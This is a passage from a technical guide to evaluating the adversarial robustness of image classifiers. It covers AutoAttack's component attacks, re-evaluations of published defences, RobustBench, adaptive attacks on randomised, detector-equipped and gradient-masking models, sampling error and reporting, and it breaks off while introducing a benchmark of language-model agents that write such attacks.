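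A single FAB run gives an upper bound on robust accuracy at every ε, because it provides a distance for each adversarial example it finds. An image with an adversarial example at distance 0.02, for instance, counts as non-robust at every ε of 0.02 or more. However, FAB's images lie almost exactly on the decision boundary, so a small disturbance, such as noise inside the model or rounding to 8-bit colour, can restore the correct label.

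### The computation for one surviving image

An image that survives all four attacks requires at least this many passes through the network:

| Attack | Forward passes | Backward passes |
|---|---|---|
| Auto-PGD, cross-entropy | 100 | 100 |
| Auto-PGD, targeted DLR | 900 | 900 |
| FAB, targeted | 900 or more | 900 or more |
| Square Attack | 5,000 | 0 |
| Total | 6,900 or more | 1,900 or more |

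AutoAttack saves time by giving each attack only the images that survived the previous ones. One published log of a run at 8/255, on a CIFAR-10 network with 93.27% clean accuracy, shows how this works:

| Attack | Images attacked | Images broken | Accuracy afterwards | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Auto-PGD, cross-entropy | 9,327 | 1,937 | 73.90% | 0.5 hours |
| Auto-PGD, targeted DLR | 7,390 | 282 | 71.08% | 3.5 hours |
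| FAB, targeted | 7,108 | 1 | 71.07% | 6.3 hours |
| Square Attack | 7,107 | 0 | 71.07% | 13.2 hours |

The first attack broke 87% of the images that the run broke, in about 2% of the run's total time. The last two attacks took 83% of the time and broke one image between them. FAB took almost twice as long per image as targeted Auto-PGD, even though both run for 900 iterations.

FAB and Square Attack were run only on images that both forms of Auto-PGD had failed to break, so this log doesn't show that they are weak on this network. To measure each attack's own strength, the evaluator has to run it on all 9,327 correctly classified images. This is necessary for comparing white-box and black-box attacks, but not for calculating the pooled figure.

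A robust network also takes much longer to evaluate than a weak one of the same size, because more images reach Square Attack.

### Re-evaluating 49 published models

Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on 49 deterministic models from published defence papers, 43 trained for l∞ robustness and six for l2. They used the original networks when they could get them and otherwise retrained the models with the published code.

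AutoAttack gave a lower robust accuracy than the original paper for every model except one. The reduction was more than 10 percentage points for 13 models and more than 30 points for eight. The median was 3.9 points, so a typical paper had overestimated robustness somewhat and a minority had overestimated it enormously. (Some papers had used only part of the test set, which could account for a small part of the difference.)

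The exception was a model by Qin and colleagues, whose robust accuracy was 52.84% under AutoAttack and 52.81% in the original paper. Qin and colleagues had run PGD with 180 restarts of 200 iterations, or up to 36,000 gradients per image. AutoAttack came within three images of their result with far less computation.

The new figures also changed the order of the models. These are five of the 25 CIFAR-10 models that Croce and Hein tested at 8/255:

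| Model | Published | AutoAttack | Published rank | New rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and Xu | 68.7% | 36.45% | 1 | 17 |
| Wang and Zhang | 66.9% | 26.93% | 2 | 22 |
| Carmon | 62.5% | 59.53% | 3 | 1 |
| Zhang and Wang | 60.6% | 36.64% | 4 | 16 |
| Mądry | 47.04% | 44.04% | 17 | 10 |

The Zhang and Xu model's published robust accuracy was about 6 points higher than the Carmon model's, but under AutoAttack it was 23 points lower. Seven models with higher published robust accuracy than the Mądry model were less robust than it under AutoAttack.

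The study covers only defences whose creators shared a model or code. Croce and Hein mention that several creators did not reply or could not help, so it is unknown how their defences would have performed.

### What each attack contributes

Each of the four attacks fails badly on at least one model. This table shows the largest gap between each attack and the strongest single attack on the same model, over all 49 models:

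| Attack | Model | Accuracy under this attack | Accuracy under the best attack | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Auto-PGD, cross-entropy | Pang (2020) | 89.48% | 0.00% | 89.5 points |
| Auto-PGD, targeted DLR | Xiao | 32.34% | 20.44% | 11.9 points |
| FAB, targeted | Xiao | 79.28% | 20.44% | 58.8 points |
| Square Attack | Pang (2019) | 88.55% | 0.01% | 88.5 points |

(Croce and Hein give 70 points for Square Attack. That figure seems to leave out a few models that they tested at less common limits, including this one at ε = 0.02.)

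Targeted Auto-PGD is the most dependable single attack. On the 28 CIFAR-10 models tested at 8/255 or 0.031, it was the strongest or tied for strongest on 22. FAB was strongest on five and Square Attack on one. Auto-PGD with cross-entropy was never the strongest, but it is still worth running first because it quickly fools the model on the easy images.

Pooling usually lowers the final figure very little. On 41 of the 49 models, the pooled accuracy was within half a point of the accuracy under the best single attack. The largest difference was 2.17 points, on the Wang and Zhang model. The main reason to run four attacks is that nobody knows in advance which ones will fail on a new model.

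### Saving computation

During development, targeted Auto-PGD alone is often enough. The robust accuracy it gave was within one point of the pooled figure on 23 of those 28 CIFAR-10 models. The other five include the Xiao model, where it overestimated robust accuracy by almost 14 points, so a final result still needs the full set of attacks.

To save computation, Wang (2026), in *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword*, tested CIFAR models on a fixed quarter of the test set. He also reduced the attack steps from 100 to 40, because most of the vulnerable images are misclassified early in the attack, and left out FAB, because it posed no threat to the models he was testing. He estimates that these changes made robust accuracy about 0.5 points higher than on the RobustBench leaderboard.

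Both reasons are sensible for ordinary adversarially trained networks, and the log above supports the second. They are less reliable for an unfamiliar defence. Leaving out FAB could have raised the Wang and Zhang model's pooled figure by up to 2.8 points.

The estimate of 0.5 points also mixes two effects. Using fewer steps and attacks can only raise the measured accuracy, whereas using a random quarter of the images can raise or lower it. For a model near 70%, the accuracy on 2,500 random test images differs from the accuracy on all 10,000 with a standard error of about 0.8 points. To separate the two effects, an evaluator could run the full AutoAttack on the same 2,500 images for one model.

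When compute is limited, it is usually better to test on fewer images than to use weaker attacks. The evaluator can calculate and report the sampling error from using fewer images, but not how much weaker attacks overstate robust accuracy.

### The objection that AutoAttack is too strong

Hesse, Bağcı and colleagues (2025) deliberately used attacks weaker than AutoAttack in *Beyond Accuracy*, which compares 326 ImageNet models on nine qualities, including adversarial robustness. Most of these models had no adversarial training, and AutoAttack left nearly all such models below 10%, which made them hard to tell apart. Hesse and colleagues therefore used FGSM and PGD, and divided the geometric mean of the two accuracies by clean accuracy.

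The average score was 0.20 with their method and 0.04 with AutoAttack. The rank correlation between the two was 0.64, so the order of the models changed considerably. They point out that most of their general conclusions stayed the same, but some of the sizes did not:

| Models | FGSM and PGD | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|
| 19 ordinary models | 0.12 | 0.03 |
| The same architectures with the A1 training recipe | 0.47 | 0.05 |
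| 11 adversarially trained models | 0.52 | 0.68 |

A1 is a 600-epoch recipe for ordinary supervised training. It appears to make models almost as robust as adversarial training does when they are tested with FGSM and PGD, but nearly all of that robustness disappears under AutoAttack. The wider spread of results under FGSM and PGD, the weaker attacks, therefore partly reflected how badly those attacks failed.

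The last row shows that the two columns are not strictly comparable. Accuracy could hardly be much higher under AutoAttack than under FGSM and PGD at the same perturbation limit ε, so Hesse and colleagues presumably used a smaller ε for AutoAttack. A smaller ε would make the collapse in the A1 models' accuracy even more striking.

Averaging a model's accuracy under two attacks overstates its robustness. If a model keeps 60% accuracy under FGSM and 5% under PGD, the geometric mean is 17%, but its true robust accuracy is at most 5%.

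Hesse and colleagues are right that models are hard to rank when almost all of them score near zero. A better solution is to keep the strong attacks and reduce ε. In *Salient Information Preserving Adversarial Training Improves Clean and Robust Accuracy*, Redgrave and Czajka (2025) ran AutoAttack on ordinary CIFAR-10 networks at several values of ε. A ResNet-18 kept 39.15% accuracy at 1/255, 6.46% at 2/255 and 0.04% at 4/255, so the smallest value leaves plenty of room for comparison.

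Lowering the limit may not work for larger photographs. Redgrave and Czajka's ordinary ResNet-50, tested on bird pictures 224 pixels wide, had only 0.15% robust accuracy at a limit of 1/255. A useful limit would have to be smaller than that, but 1/255 is already one level of an 8-bit image, so an ordinary image file could not store the resulting changes. Another option is to report the median distance that FAB finds, which can separate two models that both have zero robust accuracy at the usual limit.

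### The objection that the changes are visible

*Is RobustBench/AutoAttack a suitable Benchmark for Adversarial Robustness?* (2021) accepts that AutoAttack, the standard test, is challenging but questions its suitability. According to Hesse and colleagues, the paper argues that AutoAttack alters images so much that the adversarial examples are easy to detect, and that its results are sensitive to image resolution.

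Redgrave and Czajka's survey of 330 people offers some support for the first point. Participants judged whether bird photographs had been altered. They almost always missed changes of 1/255, but noticed more than half of the changes of 4/255 and over 80% of those of 8/255. They had seen examples beforehand, so people who were not expecting an attack would probably notice fewer.

However, this is mainly an argument about ε. Any l∞ attack with a limit of 8/255 may change each pixel value by up to 8 levels, and FGSM nearly always uses all 8. The standard limits are meant to preserve the true label, which is a weaker requirement than keeping the change invisible. An evaluator who cares about invisible changes should also test at 1/255 or 2/255.

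### Several perturbation limits

Testing at several limits can also reveal that the better of two defences depends on ε. Redgrave and Czajka compared standard adversarial training with a variant that leaves the most important parts of each training image unaltered. These are their AutoAttack results for a wide residual network on CIFAR-10, averaged over five training runs:

| Training | Clean | 1/255 | 2/255 | 4/255 | 8/255 |
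|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard adversarial training | 83.85% | 80.07% | 75.96% | 66.31% | 45.52% |
| Their variant | 86.07% | 81.26% | 75.73% | 63.04% | 36.50% |

The variant is 1.2 points ahead at 1/255 and 9.0 points behind at 8/255. A paper that reported either limit alone would mislead readers about which method is more robust. At 2/255, the difference is about the size of the variation between training runs, so neither method is clearly ahead.

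Three or four values of the perturbation limit ε are usually enough. For l∞ attacks on CIFAR-10, 1/255, 2/255, 4/255 and 8/255 cover the range from changes that people rarely notice to the usual benchmark. Each limit needs its own run because Auto-PGD and Square Attack both set their steps according to ε. The evaluator can save time by starting with the smallest limit and counting any image broken there as broken at the larger limits too.

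### Sampling error

A test set is a sample of the images that a model might meet, and a different sample would give a slightly different result. If a model has robust accuracy R on n independent test images, the standard error is

√( R(1 − R) / n )

About 95% of samples give a result within 1.96 standard errors of the long-run value. This table shows that margin in percentage points:

| Robust accuracy | 1,000 images | 2,500 images | 10,000 images |
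|---|---|---|---|
| 10% or 90% | ±1.9 | ±1.2 | ±0.6 |
| 30% or 70% | ±2.8 | ±1.8 | ±0.9 |
| 50% | ±3.1 | ±2.0 | ±1.0 |

Using ten times as many images reduces the margin of error by a factor of only about 3.2. The two decimal places in most published figures are useful for checking that a repeat run gives the same result, but of little use for predicting how the model would do on new images.

When two models are tested on the same images, the difference in their robust accuracy depends only on the images where one model withstands the attacks and the other does not. If only model A withstands them on b of the n images, and only model B on c, the difference is (b − c)/n, with a standard error of roughly √(b + c)/n. With b = 550 and c = 450 on 10,000 images, model A leads by one percentage point with a standard error of 0.32 points, so the lead is probably real. With b = 55 and c = 45 on 1,000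 images, the lead is still one point but the standard error is also one point, so the lead could easily be due to chance.

Wang's smallest reported improvement shows why papers should give these counts. His method raised one CIFAR-100 model from 42.7% to 43.1% on a quarter of the test set, a net gain of about ten images. If the two versions disagreed on 100 images, the standard error would be 0.4 points, as large as the gain.

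Robust accuracy has two sources of uncertainty besides sampling error. First, retraining with the same method gives a slightly different network each time. Redgrave and Czajka report a spread of ±0.62 points over five runs of standard adversarial training at 8/255. Second, the attack can fail to find adversarial examples that exist. For this reason, the published figure for the Wang and Zhang model was 40 points too high, about 80 times the sampling error on the full test set.

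### RobustBench

The RobustBench leaderboard ranks models by their accuracy under AutoAttack. Croce and colleagues launched it to compare defences under the same conditions, and their paper describes more than 120 evaluations. They exclude randomised models, models whose input gradients are zero, and models that run an optimisation loop to make each prediction, because such features can defeat the standard attacks without adding robustness. Models built for formal verification are welcome, according to the RobustBench package page.

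A lower figure from another evaluation can replace AutoAttack's. The maintainers accept stronger attacks and adaptive evaluations from other researchers. If a defence paper reports a lower robust accuracy than AutoAttack finds, the RobustBench site shows the paper's figure. This happened with the two leading CIFAR-10 models of October 2020. The first had 65.88% under AutoAttack, but the leaderboard listed the 65.87% from its own paper.

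Wang's 2026 paper gives the leaderboard ranks of four CIFAR-10 models that he tested at 8/255. His robust accuracies come from a reduced evaluation, so the leaderboard's figures should be about half a percentage point lower.

| Rank | Model | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Bartoldson, WideResNet-94-16 | 93.7% | 74.1% |
| 5 | Wang and Pang, WideResNet-70-16 | 93.4% | 71.3% |
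| 9 | Cui, WideResNet-28-10 | 92.9% | 67.7% |
| 43 | Jia, WideResNet-70-16 | 85.3% | 58.0% |

The best model's robust accuracy is therefore about 8 points higher than that of the October 2020 leader, but still about 20 points below its own clean accuracy. Training it took more than 10²¹ arithmetic operations, according to Wang.

### What to report

This table shows how to present the results, using invented figures for a CIFAR-10 network tested on all 10,000 images. Each attack ran on every correctly classified image, and the last column counts the images that only that attack broke.

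| Attack | 2/255 | 4/255 | 8/255 | Broken only by this attack at 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 85.00% | 85.00% | 85.00% | – |
| FGSM | 78.94% | 71.63% | 56.82% | 0 |
| Auto-PGD, cross-entropy | 77.61% | 68.30% | 48.90% | 2 |
| Auto-PGD, targeted DLR | 77.05% | 66.72% | 45.52% | 51 |
| FAB, targeted | 77.20% | 66.98% | 46.05% | 4 |
| Square Attack | 79.37% | 71.15% | 54.71% | 3 |
| All attacks, pooled | 76.98% | 66.61% | 45.41% | – |

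The pooled row gives the robust accuracy, and readers can use the other rows to check for failed attacks. Here accuracy falls as ε grows, FGSM is weaker than Auto-PGD, and Square Attack is weaker than the best gradient attacks by a normal amount. At ε = 8/255, other attacks succeeded on 11 images where targeted Auto-PGD did not, which is no cause for concern.

Someone else should be able to repeat the evaluation from the details in the paper. These are the ones to include:

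- the exact saved network, how the researchers chose that version, and whether it normalises its own inputs;
- the test images, their number, and confirmation that the denominator includes images the model already got wrong;
- the norm, every value of ε, the scale of the pixel values and the attacker's knowledge of the model;
- the name and version of the attack code, with any change from its default settings;
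- the loss, iterations, restarts and target classes for each gradient attack;
- the query limit, starting fraction, size schedule, restarts, seed and batch size for Square Attack;
- clean accuracy, accuracy under each attack and pooled accuracy, with the sampling error;
- the number of training runs and the variation between them, if the claim is about a training method;
- any adaptive attacks that the researchers tried, including those that failed.

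A comparison also needs a properly trained baseline. Under AutoAttack at 8/255, Gonçalves and colleagues' ResNet-18 with standard adversarial training had 44.28% accuracy. Redgrave and Czajka's had only 28.40%, and almost any new method would look good against it.

Before publishing, the evaluator should load the saved adversarial images, run the network on them again and recompute the pooled accuracy. The same script can check that no change exceeds ε, all colour values lie between 0 and 1, and none are missing or undefined. Publishing these images with the network's weights lets readers confirm each successful attack without rerunning it.

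A report can state the main result in one sentence: "On the 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images, the network has 85.0% clean accuracy and 45.4% robust accuracy (standard error 0.5 points) under FGSM and standard AutoAttack with an l∞ limit of 8/255."

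## Adapting the evaluation when the standard attacks do not suit the model

AutoAttack runs the same four attacks on every model. This works if the model always gives an image the same scores, if its gradient describes its behaviour, and if a wrong label is all the attacker needs. Four kinds of model break at least one of these conditions:

| Model | What goes wrong | Change to the evaluation |
|---|---|---|
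| Has random components | Scores and gradients differ from one pass to the next | Average over repeated passes |
| Contains a step with no useful derivative | The gradient is zero or wrong | Replace the step with a smooth one in the backward pass |
| Runs an optimisation or purification loop on each image | The gradient through the loop is unreliable or very expensive | Skip the loop or approximate it |
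| Has a separate detector that rejects suspicious images | A wrong label is no longer enough | Look for images that also get past the detector |

Researchers call an attack designed for one particular defence an adaptive attack. The changes in the table are the simplest examples.

### Averaging over randomness

Suppose a model adds fresh noise r to each image before classifying it. The adversarial image has to work for later draws of r too, so the attack tries to maximise the average loss over all draws. The gradient of an average is the average of the gradients, so the evaluator can estimate it from m passes on the same image:

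ĝ = (1/m) Σⱼ ∇L(x, rⱼ)

This method is called expectation over transformation. Croce and Hein use it in Auto-PGD with m = 20, which reduces the noise in the gradient by a factor of √20, or about 4.5. For example, if the derivative for a colour value averages 1 with a standard deviation of 4 between draws, and the noise is normally distributed, a single pass gives the correct sign about 60% of the time and an average of 20 passes gives it about 87% of the time. Averaging 20 passes takes 20 times as much computation, so a run of 100 iterations needs 2,000 forward and 2,000 backward passes.

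Square Attack needs a matching change. It keeps a candidate only if the margin falls below the lowest value so far, and on a noisy model that value may be due to chance. If the true margin is 1.0 and one noisy pass gives 0.2, the attack stores 0.2 and then rejects most candidates whose true margin is 0.8. Croce and Hein therefore accept a change only if it lowers the average margin over 20 forward passes. They also cut the run to 1,000 iterations to save time, but this still takes 20,000 passes per image, four times as many as the standard version.

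FAB does not suit randomised models, because the adversarial images it produces lie almost exactly on the decision boundary. If an image's margin is −0.001 and the model's noise typically shifts the margin by 0.01, the model will label the image correctly on almost half of its passes. Croce and Hein therefore do not run FAB on the first three models in the next table, though they report it for the three JEM models.

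### Results on six randomised models

Croce and Hein tested these CIFAR-10 models at 8/255. Each figure is an average over five classification runs.

| Model | Clean | Published | Auto-PGD, cross-entropy | Square Attack | Pooled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| En₅RN | 82.39% | 51.48% | 48.81% | 78.61% | 45.56% |
| Yang, with adversarial training | 84.9% | 52.8% | 30.1% | – | 26.3% |
| Yang, "pure" | 87.2% | 40.8% | 21.5% | – | 18.2% |
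| JEM-0 | 92.82% | 19.8% | 7.19% | 73.12% | 6.36% |
| JEM-1 | 92.31% | 41.8% | 9.15% | 79.25% | 8.15% |
| JEM-10 | 90.99% | 47.6% | 11.69% | 79.32% | 9.92% |

The Yang models are so slow that Croce and Hein ran only Auto-PGD on them, using 1,000 images. For the "pure" model, a sample of that size gives a standard error of about 1.2 percentage points, which is much smaller than the 22.6-point overestimate in the published figure.

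The fall from 47.6% to 9.92% on JEM-10 is even larger, but it is not evidence for averaging, because the attack did not use it. JEM-10 takes ten noisy steps that move the image towards images to which the network assigns a higher likelihood, and then classifies the result. JEM-0 skips these steps. Croce and Hein found that randomness had little influence on JEM-0, so they attacked it without averaging and reused the adversarial images on the other two versions.

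This shortcut also shows that the loop gives the model little protection. In the published figures, ten steps raised robust accuracy by about 28 points, from 19.8% to 47.6%, but on the reused images they raised it by less than 4 points. An attack aimed at JEM-10 itself might reduce that gain further.

JEM-0 kept 66.48% accuracy under FAB. If FAB had fooled the model on every image that Auto-PGD did, and half of those images had returned to the correct label, accuracy would have been about 50%. FAB therefore probably also missed some images, so the position of its images on the decision boundary may not fully explain the result.

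Pooling needs extra care when a model is random. For each image, Croce and Hein take whichever attack did better on average over five runs. If the same runs also supply the final score, luck can make the attacks look stronger than they are. Suppose the model still labels an image correctly 80% of the time under either of two attacks. The lower of the two five-run averages will be about 70% on average, so pooling appears to gain almost 10 points on this image from chance alone. Using one set of runs to choose the attack and a fresh set to score it avoids the problem. (This effect can't explain the large drops in the table, since Auto-PGD with cross-entropy produced most of each drop by itself.)

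### Replacing steps that have no derivative

The usual way to attack a model that rounds its inputs, or has another step without a useful derivative, is backward pass differentiable approximation (BPDA). The forward pass uses the real step, so the outputs are those of the actual model, but the backward pass uses the derivative of a smooth approximation to that step. For rounding, the approximation can be the identity function, which returns its input unchanged and has a derivative of 1.

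The best stand-in depends on the step it replaces. Yao, Bielik and colleagues compared three stand-ins on two CIFAR-10 defences in *Automated Discovery of Adaptive Attacks on Adversarial Defenses*, using 50 iterations of Auto-PGD with cross-entropy at 4/255. They trained the two convolutional stand-ins to imitate the real step.

| Stand-in for the backward pass | Thermometer encoding | JPEG compression |
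|---|---|---|
| Identity | 18.5% | 9.6% |
| One 1 × 1 convolution | 8.9% | 10.3% |
| Two convolutional layers with a ReLU | 3.7% | 14.9% |

Thermometer encoding is strongly non-linear, so the most flexible stand-in gives the lowest accuracy. JPEG compression returns an image close to the original, so the identity function is the best stand-in. Yao and colleagues suggest that the trained stand-ins overfitted to limited data. An evaluator who tried only one stand-in could overestimate the robustness of either defence by several points.

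An attacker can also remove a layer that hinders the attack, provided that its input and output have the same shape, generate images without it, and then test them on the complete model. Yao and colleagues took a JEM network with about 5% robust accuracy at 8/255 and added JPEG compression and a layer that distorts the output probabilities. The combination had 15.27% robust accuracy against AutoAttack, which they had extended with BPDA, but 5.24% against an attack that removed the distorting layer, so the additions had provided almost no protection.

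The same methods apply to purification loops. If the loop changes the image only slightly, the evaluator can treat it as the identity in the backward pass or attack the classifier without it. The evaluator still has to run the resulting images through the full loop and classifier, because the evaluation measures the robustness of the complete model.

### Attacking a model with a detector

When a model has a detector, an attack succeeds only if the classifier gives the wrong label and the detector accepts the image. The evaluator also has to report how many clean images the detector rejects, because a detector that rejects everything would otherwise appear perfectly robust.

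Detectors can require opposite changes to an attack. Stutz and colleagues' defence rejects images that the model classifies with low confidence, so an attack that stops as soon as the label changes may leave an image that the detector rejects. AutoAttack gave this model 77.64% robust accuracy at a limit of 0.03. Yao and colleagues reduced it to 39.54% with a sequence of three attacks and to 26.87% with eight attacks. The sequence of three included Auto-PGD with a loss that widens the gap between the top two classes' probabilities.

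Against a detector by Hu and colleagues, a fairly weak form of PGD worked better than AutoAttack, reducing accuracy to 3.07% instead of 6.25%. The PGD attack got past the detector because it did not make the classifier overconfident. A hand-designed attack that moved between the original image and an adversarial one reduced accuracy to 0%.

### An ordinary-looking front end that defeats gradient attacks

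A model can also defeat the standard attacks without any of these unusual parts. Boytsov, Joshi and Condessa (2024), in *A Curious Case of Remarkable Resilience to Gradient Attacks*, put a small convolutional denoising network in front of a trained classifier. They froze the classifier and trained only this front end on adversarial examples, for at most one epoch at a learning rate of around one millionth. The front end is fully differentiable and has a skip connection, which adds the input to the output and normally helps gradients pass through a network.

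The front end barely changes the image, so the attacker can get around it by computing the gradient of the classifier alone. The table gives results on 500 CIFAR-10 images at 8/255. In each ensemble, the program picks one of three networks at random for every prediction or gradient.

| Model | No attack | PGD, 50 steps | AutoAttack's gradient attacks | Square Attack | PGD around the front end |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
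| ResNet-18 | 91% | 0% | – | 1% | – |
| ResNet-18 with front end | 91% | 88% | 75% | 1% | 0% |
| Vision transformer with front end | 97% | 96% | 85% | 1% | 0% |
| Ensemble of three ResNet-18s | 92% | 2% | – | 76% | – |
| Ensemble of three with front ends | 91% | 89% | 70% | 74% | 3% |

(For the ensemble with front ends, the 70% pools Auto-PGD, using averaged gradients, with Square Attack.)

Square Attack exposes the problem immediately on a single model. The random ensemble mostly stops Square Attack, because a change that helps fool one network may not help fool the next. The ensemble doesn't stop PGD, because the networks share an architecture and an adversarial example for one usually fools the others. Putting a front end on each network stops PGD too, so the combination resists both kinds of attack but has almost no real robustness.

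The most misleading result came from adversarially trained classifiers. Boytsov and colleagues trained three such classifiers with a perturbation limit of 2/255, added front ends and combined them in a random ensemble. The ensemble's accuracy was 90.8% under Auto-PGD and Square Attack at 8/255, almost 20 points above the best RobustBench figure they list. Adversarial images built on the classifiers without their front ends reduced it to 18.2%. A single model of this type had an accuracy of 92.4% under the gradient attacks, 41.0% when Square Attack was added, and 15.2% on images built without the front end.

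Raising the perturbation limit ε was a better test for this problem than counting zeros in the gradient. Accuracy under gradient attacks stayed above zero even at ε = 1, where the attacker can replace the whole image. Counting zeros would not have revealed the problem, since Boytsov and colleagues found no infinite or undefined gradients, and only 10% to 30% of the values were smaller than 0.01 in size.

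AutoAttack can work against a random ensemble whose members have useful gradients, so randomness alone was not why Auto-PGD failed. Boytsov and colleagues also built random ensembles from three different architectures, with adversarial training but no front ends. For the ensemble trained at 8/255, ordinary PGD left 64% accuracy and AutoAttack left 47%, slightly below the average of 52% that PGD left when it attacked the member networks separately.

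### AutoAttack's warning about random models

AutoAttack checks whether a model is random and, if so, prints a warning that recommends its randomised version, but continues the attack. Boytsov and colleagues call the warning easy to miss and say they had applied AutoAttack to randomised defences themselves without knowing it could fail.

The recommended version also runs only the two forms of Auto-PGD, each with 20 gradient passes per step. It leaves out Square Attack, so someone who follows the warning loses the black-box check for gradient masking. Boytsov and colleagues added Square Attack back for their ensembles, but it helped little.

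Randomness can also be accidental. A PyTorch model left in training mode, for example, keeps dropout on, which disables random units on every forward pass. The fix is to switch the model to evaluation mode rather than use the randomised attacks.

### Designing an adaptive attack by hand

*On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, the 2020 paper by Tramèr and colleagues, broke all 13 defences it examined. Yao and colleagues summarise the method as an expert starting from an existing attack, such as PGD, and adapting it to the defence's weak points. The main options are to tune settings such as the number of steps, replace parts of the network that obstruct the attack, and change the loss. Breaking the 13 defences required nine different loss functions.

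Each of the 13 defences already came with an adaptive attack from its own creators, but all of those attacks were too weak. An attack that a paper calls "adaptive" may therefore still be a weak test. Readers need to know which part of the defence the attack was meant to get around and whether it did.

The front end hardly changes the image, so to adapt the evaluation to the front-end model, the evaluator could remove the front end, attack the classifier alone, and test the resulting adversarial images on the complete model. This attack takes a few lines of code, but no fixed set of attacks includes it, because it depends on knowing how the model is built.

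### Searching for an adaptive attack automatically

Yao and colleagues turned these choices into a search. Their 2021 tool, Adaptive AutoAttack, works in this order:

1. Run Auto-PGD with cross-entropy on versions of the model that have a layer removed or a BPDA stand-in, and keep the version that gives the strongest attack.
2. Try 64 combinations of attack, settings and loss on 100 images.
3. Keep the best quarter, double the number of images and repeat until one combination remains.
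4. Remove the images that this attack breaks, then search for another attack on the rest. The usual limit is three attacks.

The tool generates adversarial images using the modified model but counts an attack as successful only if the original model also misclassifies the image. Its attacks include FGSM, PGD, Auto-PGD, FAB and Square Attack, with several loss functions for each.

Yao and colleagues compared it with AutoAttack on 24 CIFAR-10 defences. On ten of them, it broke between 3.0% and 50.8% more of the images. On the other 14 it was about as strong, and its attacks typically ran twice as fast once the search had finished. These are some of the results:

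| Defence | AutoAttack | Automated search |
|---|---|---|
| Carmon, adversarial training | 59.53% | 59.51% |
| Gowal, adversarial training | 62.80% | 62.79% |
| Adversarial training with random rotation | 49.53% | 41.99% |
| Guo, input transformations | 22.30% | 12.14% |
| Xiao, with adversarial training | 64.91% | 63.56%, or 17.70% with more time |
| Stutz, with a detector | 77.64% | 39.54%, or 26.87% with eight attacks |

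The two largest gains depended on extra computation. For the Xiao model, the longer attack took 2,280 minutes, compared with 157 for AutoAttack, and the search took another 1,548. Adaptation and computation both contributed to that result, but the comparison doesn't show how much each one added.

The search is also limited to the parts its designers supplied. Tramèr and colleagues reduced one defence to 0.16% accuracy with NES, an attack that estimates gradients from output scores. When Yao and colleagues removed NES from the tool, it still found an attack that reduced the defence's accuracy to 2.31%, so it could partly make up for the missing method.

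### When fixed attacks are enough

AutoAttack's fixed settings are useful mainly because they are hard to under-tune and give comparable results. The strength of an adaptive attack depends on the skill and effort of whoever designs it. If two defences each keep 50% accuracy under different adaptive attacks, one may still be much less robust because it faced a weaker attack.

A defence can fit a fixed test without becoming robust, even if nobody intended it to. For example, Boytsov and colleagues trained their front end with an ordinary adversarial objective, and this produced masked gradients.

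On five leading adversarially trained models, Yao and colleagues' search found robust accuracy at most 0.08 points lower than AutoAttack did, so AutoAttack is probably enough for a new variant of adversarial training with an ordinary architecture. A model with a new component also needs an adaptive attack aimed at that component. A useful first step is to compare the model with the same network without the component. If the component seems to add robustness, adversarial images made on the simpler network should be among the first attacks used to test whether the gain is real.

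### The same attack in different libraries

The same attack can behave differently from one implementation to another. *AttackBench* (Cinà, Rony and colleagues, 2024) tested 102 implementations of about 20 gradient-based attacks, taken from six libraries and the original authors' code. Each implementation was allowed a combined total of 2,000 forward and backward passes per image. A wrapper around the model counted the passes and saved the best adversarial image, because some implementations return the last image they tried even if an earlier one was better.

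They scored each attack by its optimality, which covers every perturbation limit at once. The calculation plots robust accuracy against ε and measures the area A under the curve. A stronger attack has a smaller area. The score compares it with the area A* for the best result on each image from all the attacks together:

optimality = (ρε₀ − A) / (ρε₀ − A*)

Here ρ is clean accuracy and ε₀ is the smallest perturbation limit at which the combined attacks reduce accuracy to zero. If ρ is 0.9, ε₀ is 0.1, A is 0.036 and A* is 0.030, the optimality is 0.054/0.060, or 90%.

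Under the l∞ norm, targeted Auto-PGD came first on CIFAR-10 with 97.6% and the untargeted form came second with 97.5%, while FGSM scored 62.9%. Targeted Auto-PGD also came first on ImageNet, with 99.2%. The test is demanding for Auto-PGD because the attack requires a chosen ε, so its passes had to be split among ten runs at different limits.

But those scores come from the best implementation of each attack. Other implementations of the same attack did much worse, even with the same number of passes. ART and AdvLib in this table are two of the libraries. The l1 norm is the sum of the absolute values of all the changes.

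| Untargeted Auto-PGD | Stronger implementation | Weaker implementation |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, l∞ | Original, 97.5% | ART, 77.5% |
| CIFAR-10, l1 | Original, 90.9% | ART, 25.6% |
| ImageNet, l∞ | AdvLib, 97.0% | Original, 39.1% |
| ImageNet, l2 | AdvLib, 95.9% | Original, 36.2% |

Cinà and colleagues trace the l1 gap to a default setting. ART starts from five random points while the original code starts from one, so ART used up its passes before trying the smaller limits. With unlimited passes, the extra starts would have helped.

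For ImageNet, the original code used cross-entropy and AdvLib used DLR, but this difference seems unlikely to explain a gap of almost 60 points. On an adversarially trained ImageNet network at 4/255, Croce and Hein measured 31.0% accuracy with cross-entropy and 32.0% with untargeted DLR. Three of the four ImageNet models in AttackBench were also adversarially trained.

Cinà and colleagues describe three attack programs that crash, including the Torchattacks version of DeepFool, which fails on certain labels. Their detailed results also show that on three CIFAR-10 models, Torchattacks' Auto-PGD made one forward pass per image and no backward passes, so it never attacked anything. With one image per batch, it scored 98.5%, which suggests a conflict between the library and how the benchmark handles batches.

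The three runs that changed no images also show a problem with the optimality scores. By definition they should score 0, but they received between 56% and 62%, apparently because the published calculation treats images on which the attack failed differently from the definition. The leading attacks' scores should be less affected, since those attacks succeeded on every image or nearly every one, but a middling score is hard to interpret without the attack's success rate.

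AttackBench includes only gradient-based methods, so it doesn't cover Square Attack, but the lesson about software applies to Square Attack too. Before using an unfamiliar library, an evaluator can run it on a public model with a known result and count the forward and backward passes. If a run of 100 iterations makes only one pass, it has failed, even if the program reports no error.

### Language models as evaluators

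Writing an adaptive attack takes an expert's time, so researchers have tested whether language models can do it. In *AutoAdvExBench*, Carlini, Rando and colleagues (2025) gave language-model agents the description and code of a defence and asked for adversarial images that defeat it. Scoring is simple because a program can run the defended model on the images and measure its accuracy.

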